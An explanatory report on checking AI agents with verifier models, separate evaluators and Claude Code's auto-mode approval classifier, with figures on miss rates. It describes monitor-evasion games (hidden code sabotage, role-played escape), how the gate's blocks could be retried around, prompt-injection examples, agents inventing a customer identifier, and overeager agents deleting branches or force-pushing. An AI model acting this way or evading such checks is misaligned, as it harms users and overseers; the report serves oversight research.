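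Part of the difference may arise because Alibaba made both the verifier and the stronger generator. But Zhou and colleagues found the same trend with nearly all their verifiers. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which a verifier can spot without knowing the answer. A strong generator may overlook a case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent but reaches the wrong conclusion.

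Harder problems mainly led the verifiers to raise more false alarms. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so they lost the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. In 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

Zhou and colleagues also compared a cheap verifier, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o. The cheap verifier did about as well as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on the work of strong generators. But in those cases neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about ten points, so the cheap one could replace GPT-4o mainly where neither helped much.

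Pairing a weak generator with a strong verifier worked better than the reverse. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Across whole datasets, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. If a developer can afford only one strong model, these results favour using it as the verifier, at least where the weak generator can find the right answer in a few attempts.

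The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and frontier models have since become much stronger. The trends also held for reasoning models and for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the exact miss rates are weak evidence of how a current generator and verifier would perform together.

### Many weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers can do better together than any one of them. Weaver, a system described by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines 33 open models of between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Some are general models prompted to act as judges, and others are reward models, which developers train to score answers. (The "gap" in the title has a different meaning from Song's. It is how often a correct answer was available but the verifiers failed to pick it, so a better verifier makes it smaller.)

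It is hard to know which verifiers to trust without marking thousands of answers by hand. Weaver converts every score to a vote for or against an answer and drops verifiers that seem uninformative. It then estimates how reliable the rest are from how often they agree with one another. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how common right answers are.

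Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. Taking its first answer gave an average accuracy of 68.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 72.2%. Choosing answers by a plain average of the scores from ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, while Weaver reached 87.7%. Even a perfect verifier would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was right. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model at the time, scored 86.7% with one attempt.

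Weaver uses a lot of computing, though, because it makes more than 30 model calls for every candidate answer and many of its "weak" verifiers are as large as the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. On a set of difficult science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper reports a 99.97% saving in computing, although its totals for each question imply about 97%. The small model was trained on 80% of the dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. This is good evidence that a tiny verifier can learn to check the kind of question it was trained on, but a shop would still have to train one for refunds.

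### When the generator is trying to get past the check

All these experiments concern honest mistakes. But *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models instructed to defeat their overseer. In one of its four games, a model hid a harmful flaw in a working program and a guard model had to notice it. In another, a model playing an AI system tried to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tried to stop it.

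One study measured models' general ability in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. From curves fitted to the results, it estimated how often a weaker model acting as a guard would succeed against a model 400 points stronger, assuming the best number of intermediate models between them. The estimates were between 9% and 14% in three games. In the fourth, a debate between two models, the estimate was 52%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

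The games differed in who benefited more from greater ability. In the game with hidden code flaws, stronger attackers won more often, mainly because their sabotaged programs still worked; their flaws were no harder to spot. In the debate and the escape game, greater ability helped the guard more than its opponent. The games are simplified and the deception is role-played, so the percentages are not forecasts for a deployed agent. The results do suggest that the design of a check can matter as much as the difference in ability.

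### When both models make the same mistake

Multiplying two error rates can give a misleading estimate of a supervised system's risk. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and its verifier missed 10% of the faulty refunds in a test set. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives an estimate that ten bad refunds, or 1% of the total, will get through.

The calculation is right only if the agent's mistakes are no harder for the verifier to catch than the ones in the test set. Suppose 60 of the 100 bad refunds are for subscription renewals that the agent mistook for duplicate charges, and the verifier tends to make the same mistake. It misses 55 of those and 4 of the other 40, so 59 bad refunds get through instead of ten. Adding a second verifier that also missed 10% in testing would seem to leave only one bad refund, but if it misreads renewals too, most of the 55 will still get through. The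 miss rate in the formula must be measured on errors from the generator that the verifier will check.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

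Models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. A faulty answer key could also make two good models appear to make the same mistake. But neither explanation easily accounts for the higher agreement between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

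Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on about 81% of four-option questions even if their errors are unrelated, mostly because both are right. A similarity score of zero means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. If these two models agree on 90% of the questions instead, their score is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

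Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Anyone choosing between the two models by these scores would have picked the less accurate one. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

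When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, the judging model overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A cheap model that checks a strong one by solving the problem again will therefore reject some of the strong model's correct answers.

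### What matters besides size

Related models share mistakes, so a verifier from a different family should catch more errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models checking their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, it found that checking across families is particularly effective. Using a different family also avoids the most obvious form of leniency, a model's tendency to approve its own work. But Goel and Kim both found that errors become more alike as models improve, so the benefit may be smaller between two frontier models than between two older ones.

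Asking the same model in different ways can also provide some variety. Song and colleagues had models judge an answer by estimating the probability that it was correct, by giving a reasoned verdict of right or wrong, and by giving a reasoned score out of ten. The resulting judgements were only weakly correlated. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gained 3.7. However, requiring answers to pass all three also rejects more correct ones.

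Extra information can make up for a model's smaller size. A small model that can see the ledger can catch a refund for a charge that never happened, while a far larger model that sees only the agent's summary has no way to detect it. The trivia experiment shows the same limit, since the model checking each answer had no source to consult. Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on their own filtered answers, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the answers, and no new information entered the process to replace it.

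Tools help when a model can identify what to check but makes mistakes while checking it. A verifier that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, which could prevent some of the false alarms that Zhou and colleagues traced to the verifier's own faulty solutions. A cheap model can sometimes write the better tool. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested model-written Python checks on competition mathematics answers from a model the checks had not been built on. The checks written by Gemini 3.1 Flash had an F1 score of 91.6, compared with 77.3 for the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro and 74.8 for GPT-5.4. On programming problems, however, GPT-5.4's checks were far better than the rest.

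The easiest change is often to ask the checker a narrower question. Answering "Is this plan sound?" may require as much ability as writing the plan, but "Does this action fit the task the user gave?" requires much less. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, asked roughly the second question of GPT-4o-mini and four small models (4 to 14 billion parameters), showing each the original task and a proposed tool call. The models blocked between 93.0% and 98.5% of the harmful calls that came from prompt injection or from false documents planted in the agent's knowledge base. Calls from malicious plugins, which do their stated job while secretly doing something else, were harder to recognise.

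Such a verifier can be too small to work. Simpler language classifiers, which judge whether one statement follows from another, caught fewer than 10% of the harmful calls. False alarms were a problem even though the attacks were synthetic and the attacker did not adapt to the judge. Ge calculates that if one call in a hundred were harmful, only 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best small model would actually be harmful. Some developers therefore send the calls a cheap model blocks to a stronger model before involving a person.

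A developer can't predict from any of these properties what a given verifier will miss. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. The shop could collect a few hundred refunds that its agent got wrong, mix them with correct ones, and count how many of the wrong ones the cheap model accepts. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model, because a better generator will make different and probably less obvious mistakes.

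## How does a separate evaluator improve long tasks?

Most verifiers described so far judge a single answer or action. An agent that spends hours building an application makes thousands of small choices, and a verdict of "wrong" at the end gives it little idea what to repair. Developers of long-running agents therefore add an evaluator that writes feedback on what the agent should fix in its next attempt.

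*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by Prabaker and Wilson (2026) about their work at Anthropic, describes three ways long runs go wrong. An agent can lose track of earlier decisions as its working material piles up. It can attempt too much at once and leave features half built. It can also accept an unfinished result, such as a button that looks right but does nothing. A separate evaluator mainly helps catch unfinished results, which are easy to miss because the product looks convincing.

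### From one sentence to a list of tests

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes such a system in detail. Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, wanted the company's model, Claude, to build complete web applications without human help. The harness runs three agents on the same model, each with its own instructions.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The specification describes what the product should do and leaves most technical details open, because a wrong detail this early would cause errors in everything built on it. The generator then builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

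Before the generator writes any code for a stage, it writes a file proposing what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reads the proposal and objects if the generator plans to build the wrong thing or if the tests are weak. The two exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. For the level editor stage of a game-making application, they agreed on 27 criteria.

When the generator finishes a stage, the evaluator tests the running application in a browser using Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, type and take screenshots. It also checks the server and the database. It then grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage fails if any grade is below its minimum, so an attractive page can't make up for a broken function. After a failure, the generator receives a written account of what went wrong.

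In the level editor, a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the start and end of the user's drag. Elsewhere, a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The evaluator found this second fault by using the application. Prabaker said it had passed the unit tests, which check pieces of code separately.

### A $9 game maker and a $200 one

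Rajasekaran gave the full harness and a single agent, both running Claude Opus 4.5, the same request for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's application looked plausible, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to the keyboard. The code connecting them to the game engine was broken. In the harness's version, the character moved and the game was playable, although the character sometimes overlapped platforms it landed on.

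This was a demonstration by one engineer, Rajasekaran, who built the harness, ran each system once and judged the results. The harness also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages and had access to Anthropic's guidance on visual design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. Rajasekaran could have made the comparison fairer by spending $200 on 22 runs of the single agent and keeping the best result. The evaluator's logs are better evidence that it helped, because they record specific faults the generator had left in its work. Prabaker called the harness run an expensive experiment, and Wilson said the full pattern mainly suits new projects.

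Anthropic has since made the separate evaluator a product feature called Outcomes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that task success rose by up to 10 points compared with ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. *Claude Managed Agents* reports a gain of the same size in internal tests on producing structured files. These figures come from the seller, and "up to" gives the best result rather than the typical one.

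### Why separation did not cure leniency

Rajasekaran found that agents asked to grade their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

A separate evaluator probably helps partly because an agent grades its own work using the same assumptions it made while producing it. If it assumed a function worked when it wrote the code, it still assumes so when it checks the code. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's product, gives the example of an agent writing a research brief. The agent won't reopen a source it has already cited, so it won't notice that it has misremembered a quotation. The guide's evaluator starts with only the finished brief and the grading criteria. Prabaker's team tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning but decided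 against it because the generator's mistaken confidence could carry over.

A fresh start removes only that source of leniency. According to Rajasekaran, language models also tend to judge other language models' work leniently, and an evaluator built on the same model as the generator is likely to share some of its errors. Rajasekaran's early evaluators found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested the obvious paths through an application but skipped the unusual ones.

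Rajasekaran therefore read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disputed, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions to prevent them. For visual design, the instructions also included sample designs with detailed scores. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds, but Rajasekaran found this far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach. Rajasekaran gives no figures for how often it agreed with a person, so its miss rate is unknown. It also learned its standard from one engineer. Prabaker said the scores help track progress within a product but are hard to compare between products.

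The wording of the criteria matters as much as the evaluator's general strictness. Nowicki and Bhat warn that an evaluator will approve everything by default. If the criterion is that a brief on electric-car charging "covers demand charges" (the fees a station pays for its peak power use), the evaluator can pass the brief because it has a paragraph on the subject. The evaluator has to find a number if the criterion requires a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs.

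In the worked example, the criteria also required a charging company's profit or loss, cited to its official annual or quarterly report. The first draft cited a news article. The second cited a document on the US financial regulator's website, but the evaluator recognised it as a company press release and rejected it. The third cited the company's filed accounts and passed. The press release would have passed under a looser criterion, such as "cite the regulator's website".

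### What a better model made unnecessary

Developers add each part of a harness because they think the model can't manage without it, but a newer model may not need it. An earlier Anthropic harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. To compensate, the harness stopped the agent and started a new one with notes from the last. Opus 4.5 no longer rushed, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says the restarts had become "dead weight".

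When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran tried removing more parts one by one, because an earlier attempt to cut many at once had given worse results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered. Rajasekaran removed the stages first, since Opus 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator then tested the whole application after the build instead of after each feature. Rajasekaran kept the planner because, without it, the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

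Rajasekaran tested the simpler harness by having it build a browser-based music production program. The run took three hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. After the first build, the evaluator reported that users could not drag music clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. After the second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

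The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. But the two rounds of rebuilding that followed the first two cost another $42.77, so testing and repair together made up more than two fifths of the total. The evaluator also couldn't judge the music, because Claude cannot hear. Prabaker and Wilson reported that the people who listened thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

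Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using when the model can't reliably do a task alone. With Opus 4.5, the test applications were near the limit of what the model could do alone, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could reliably do many of the same tasks alone, which made the evaluator "unnecessary overhead" for them, but the evaluator still helped with the harder parts. Rajasekaran based this conclusion on reading logs and using the results, not on success rates for Opus 4.6 with and without the evaluator. A developer can test it by removing the evaluator from a few representative jobs and counting the faults that remain.

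The reasons for removing an evaluator don't apply to every check. Anthropic urges developers to strip down their harnesses, but in the same article it suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. An evaluator becomes less useful as first attempts improve, but a single bad payment can be enough to justify requiring approval.

### Checks written by the planner

Rajasekaran's comparison changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the quality of the checks contributed. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly with a system called VeriMAP. Its planner, GPT-4.1, divides a task into subtasks and writes the checks for each one. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, then does the subtasks without seeing the overall task.

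Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for GPT-4o-mini to judge a result in words. A subtask passes only if it passes every check. If it fails, the worker model receives the error message or an explanation and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner reads the record of the failure and writes a new plan.

The table shows the share of tasks solved by VeriMAP, by each model working alone, and by a version of VeriMAP in which the planner writes no checks and a general-purpose verifier judges each subtask against its instructions.

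| System | News questions | Basic coding | Hard coding | School maths | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Plan, no verifier | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Plan, general verifier | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP, first plan only | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |
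| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

Dividing a task into steps can lower accuracy when the steps aren't checked. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of school math problems on its own but only 57.2% when it worked through a plan without checks. A general verifier recovered most of the loss, and the planner's own checks recovered all of it.

The checks also made replanning more useful. Replanning raised VeriMAP's score on hard coding tasks from 31.1% to 40.5% but did not improve the version with the general verifier. A new plan can only improve on the old one if the system detects a failure and has some information about its cause.

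VeriMAP's advantage over GPT-4.1 working alone is less impressive, at 0.4 points on olympiad problems and about four points (three of 74 problems) on hard coding. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, the advantage on olympiad problems grew to 9.8 points. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already good at a task, writing a good plan for it may be harder than doing it.

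One olympiad problem shows how a planner's check can catch an error that a general verifier misses. The problem asks for a value of *x* that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of *a*. The worker rearranged the equation to express *a* as a fraction and answered that *x* could be 2 or −2, because both make the bottom of the fraction zero. But −2 also makes the top zero, so the original equation holds for every *a*. The general verifier checked only that one step and accepted both answers. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python check that used the original equation. This check rejected −2, and the worker corrected the answer.

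VeriMAP's checks caught few of the wrong answers on olympiad problems. They passed wrong answers on 55.4% of the problems, compared with 65.4% for the general verifier. If these are shares of all the problems, as they appear to be, VeriMAP's checks missed at least four fifths of the wrong answers. The checks did better on difficult coding tasks, passing wrong programs on 23% of them, while the general verifier seems to have passed every wrong program. But VeriMAP's checks also rejected correct programs on 21.6% of the tasks, while the general verifier rejected none.

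### When a blocked agent cannot recover

Feedback helps only if the generator can act on it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers under rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. The 94% figure in Dantas and colleagues' review comes from this experiment.

They compared three designs. In the first, a model acted directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and verified each proposed action using general checks. In the third, the verifier's instructions also included the airline's or shop's rules. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and could try again, up to three times. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the share completed without breaking a rule in brackets.

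| Model and customers | No verifier | General checks | Checks with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Verification changed the completion rate very little and noticeably improved safety only for GLM-4-9B with airline customers. Adding the rules to the verifier's instructions brought no further improvement, perhaps because the agent already had them. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for), and this extra use is the "tax" in the title.

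The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one retail case, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but would not share personal details. The agent, which had no verifier, looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted this as identification. 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs contained such a violation. The verifier reportedly stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but that figure must exclude most of these violations, because the verifier made far too few rejections in the whole study to have caught them at that rate.

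A rejection works well when it points to something the agent can do next. In one airline task, the verifier blocked a change of flight because the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity. The agent asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely after receiving the details. But Sah and colleagues found that agents failed to recover after nearly 85% of interventions. In the 28 runs that used all three attempts, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped. The system then let the last proposal through, so the verifier's verdict was not binding.

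The study did not sort tasks by length, but it recorded how many were complete after a given number of conversation turns. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without a verifier and 9.3% with a verifier that had the rules. After 15 turns, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. Verification therefore delayed success more than it prevented it. GLM-4-9B needed up to 30 turns to reach its final score.

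Longer conversations did not solve the problem. In a separate test with retail customers, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with a limit of 30, and raising the limit to 80 brought no further improvement. The same model completed about 20% in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues say the two sets of scores are not comparable because the simulated customers behaved differently each time, but that seems a weak explanation for such a large gap.

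Both models are small, and a stronger one might recover from a rejection much more often. To address the invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This remedy doesn't depend on the model, but they did not test it.

### Building for the evaluator

A generator that repeatedly receives feedback from an evaluator gets better at satisfying the evaluator's criteria, which may differ from what the user wants. Rajasekaran saw a mild form of this in an earlier experiment on web page design. The grading criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", and the designs began to look alike. Rajasekaran had not expected one phrase to steer the generator this way.

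Both agents had the criteria in their instructions, so the wording affected the work before the evaluator graded anything. Even the first designs were noticeably better than those the model made without the criteria. But this means the person who writes the criteria is also giving design instructions, perhaps without realising it. In the Outcomes product, the writing agent starts with the task, and only the evaluator sees the full criteria. The writing agent still learns about the criteria through feedback, one failure at a time.

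The criteria also gave originality more weight than usability, because Claude's pages were already usable but dull. For a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a neat dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional gallery where visitors move from room to room through doorways. Rajasekaran admired the change, but a visitor who wants the opening hours might prefer the ninth version, and an evaluator that rewards originality is unlikely to take that into account.

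Scores generally rose over the rounds and the designs grew more complex, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. A system that always delivers the final version, or the one with the highest score, sometimes won't deliver the version a person would have chosen. Saving every version and showing the supervisor a few would take little effort.

In the game maker, the evaluator enforced the planner's specification, which went well beyond the user's one-sentence request. Rajasekaran had instructed the planner to be ambitious and to add AI features, so the specification included an AI character generator, sound effects and links for sharing games. If the specification had been wrong about what the user wanted, the evaluator would have enforced the error. The specification is much shorter than the code, so a user could correct it before the six-hour build.

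Even 27 criteria for one stage did not cover everything a player would notice. The finished application did not show users that they had to create characters before filling a level, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. Rajasekaran found both problems by trying to make and play a game.

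## How do automatic approval gates decide which actions may run?

An evaluator can reject a draft after it is written, because a bad draft does no harm until somebody uses it, but a command that deletes a database has to be checked before it runs. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and anyone who tired of the prompts could turn them off, which left no check. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an approval gate in which a model makes most of these decisions instead of the user.

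Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's gate, auto mode, and how often it erred in tests in March 2026. The gate has to stop a harmful action whatever caused it. An agent may understand the goal but go further than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared server for a test server, or it may obey an instruction hidden in a web page. It could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, because it had collected examples of both.

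### One command, from proposal to verdict

In one of those examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and share others with their team on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server and tried to delete those whose names matched a pattern.

In auto mode, Claude Code first compares such a command with any rules that the user or her employer has written. A deny rule blocks it, and an allow rule normally lets it run without any model reading it. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as one for every command that starts with "python", because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of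 users inside OpenAI had written that same rule for Codex, the company's coding agent.

If no rule matches, Claude Code allows actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching for a word, and edits to files inside the project folder. Edits can do harm, but the developer can inspect them later through version control, which records the history of a project's files. The exceptions include Claude Code's own settings files, because an agent that could freely edit its own permissions could remove the need for approval.

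Deleting branches on a shared server is neither a read nor a project edit, so the command goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to block it. In the first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the command, the command runs. If it does, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The system saves computation by using written reasoning only for flagged commands. It can also reuse most of the first stage's processing in the second, because only the final instruction differs.

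The reasoning stage checks the command against more than twenty block rules, including rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and skipping a required review. Then it looks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists. Finally, it checks what the user authorised. Here the deletion is irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine, so the classifier should block the command.

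### After a block

The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. The agent could, for example, delete only the local branches, or show the user the list and ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason is usually only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". A rule name may be less useful than the specific reason that let an agent recover in one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks.

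After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through, just as repeated attempts can get a wrong answer past a verifier.

The limit is much weaker in unattended runs. In March, Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached the limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so an overnight run can accumulate any number of refusals without stopping. When the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

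Checking for the user's consent is harder when one agent hands part of its job to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does appears authorised. CaMeL had the same problem with chains of agents. Auto mode therefore checks the task at handover, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It also checks each of the second agent's actions and reviews its work at the end, in case something it read along the way had redirected it. If this last check finds a problem, auto mode only warns the first agent.

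### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's other text and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they might lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. An agent about to delete a folder may write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the folder is its own, and a classifier that reads this may allow the deletion. Anthropic also removes tool results, because they can contain text written by strangers. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the action because the user did not ask the agent to send passwords to an outside address.

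The agent still reads the file, so a separate check scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to redirect it. A successful attack would have to get past this scan, redirect the agent, and make it issue a command that passes a classifier whose input excludes the attacker's text.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it do worse on the company's set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

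Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, picked the closest match by name, or made it up. The command is the same in each case, so this classifier couldn't apply the rule that Sah and colleagues proposed against invented identifiers.

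Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. It now reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, so a developer's rules there reach both the classifier and the agent, though a model still has to interpret them. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the classifier is told whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Software can establish these facts without asking the agent, so they restore some of the missing information without exposing the classifier to the agent's arguments for its actions.

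### How often the gate is wrong

The March tests used 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary work | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage considers only actions that the fast filter has flagged, and the only change it can make is to release them, so adding it was bound to move the two rates in opposite directions. By these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

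The 17% is a rough estimate based on nine of 52 actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. (The fast filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well miss those too.

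The invented leaks were much easier to catch than the real overeager actions, even though many of the leaks were disguised. This is partly because sending a password to a stranger is wrong in nearly any conversation, whereas deleting a branch is wrong only if the user didn't want it deleted.

The miss rate also depends heavily on how clearly users word their requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. It missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, or 70.3% counting only those the classifier reviewed. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was different.

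Anthropic has also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160, succeeded against the same models without a gate, so the test shows almost nothing about how much the gate helps. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with Codex's gate. Anthropic chose the comparison, however, and OpenAI released a new version of its gate shortly afterwards.

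### Consent to something else

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review). The agent decides to do this with a force push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server and can erase a colleague's work. The classifier identifies the force push as dangerous but treats the user's request as permission for it.

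In the message, the user consents to the goal but not to this way of reaching it. The user may have been thinking of a spelling mistake in the description. The classifier makes the same error when it treats a user's approval of one action earlier in the session as approval for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every wording it tried did more harm than good.

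A person can make this mistake too, but she can ask when a request is ambiguous. The classifier can only allow or block, so it has to guess. The agent can ask after a refusal, but auto mode also encourages it to keep working without stopping for questions.

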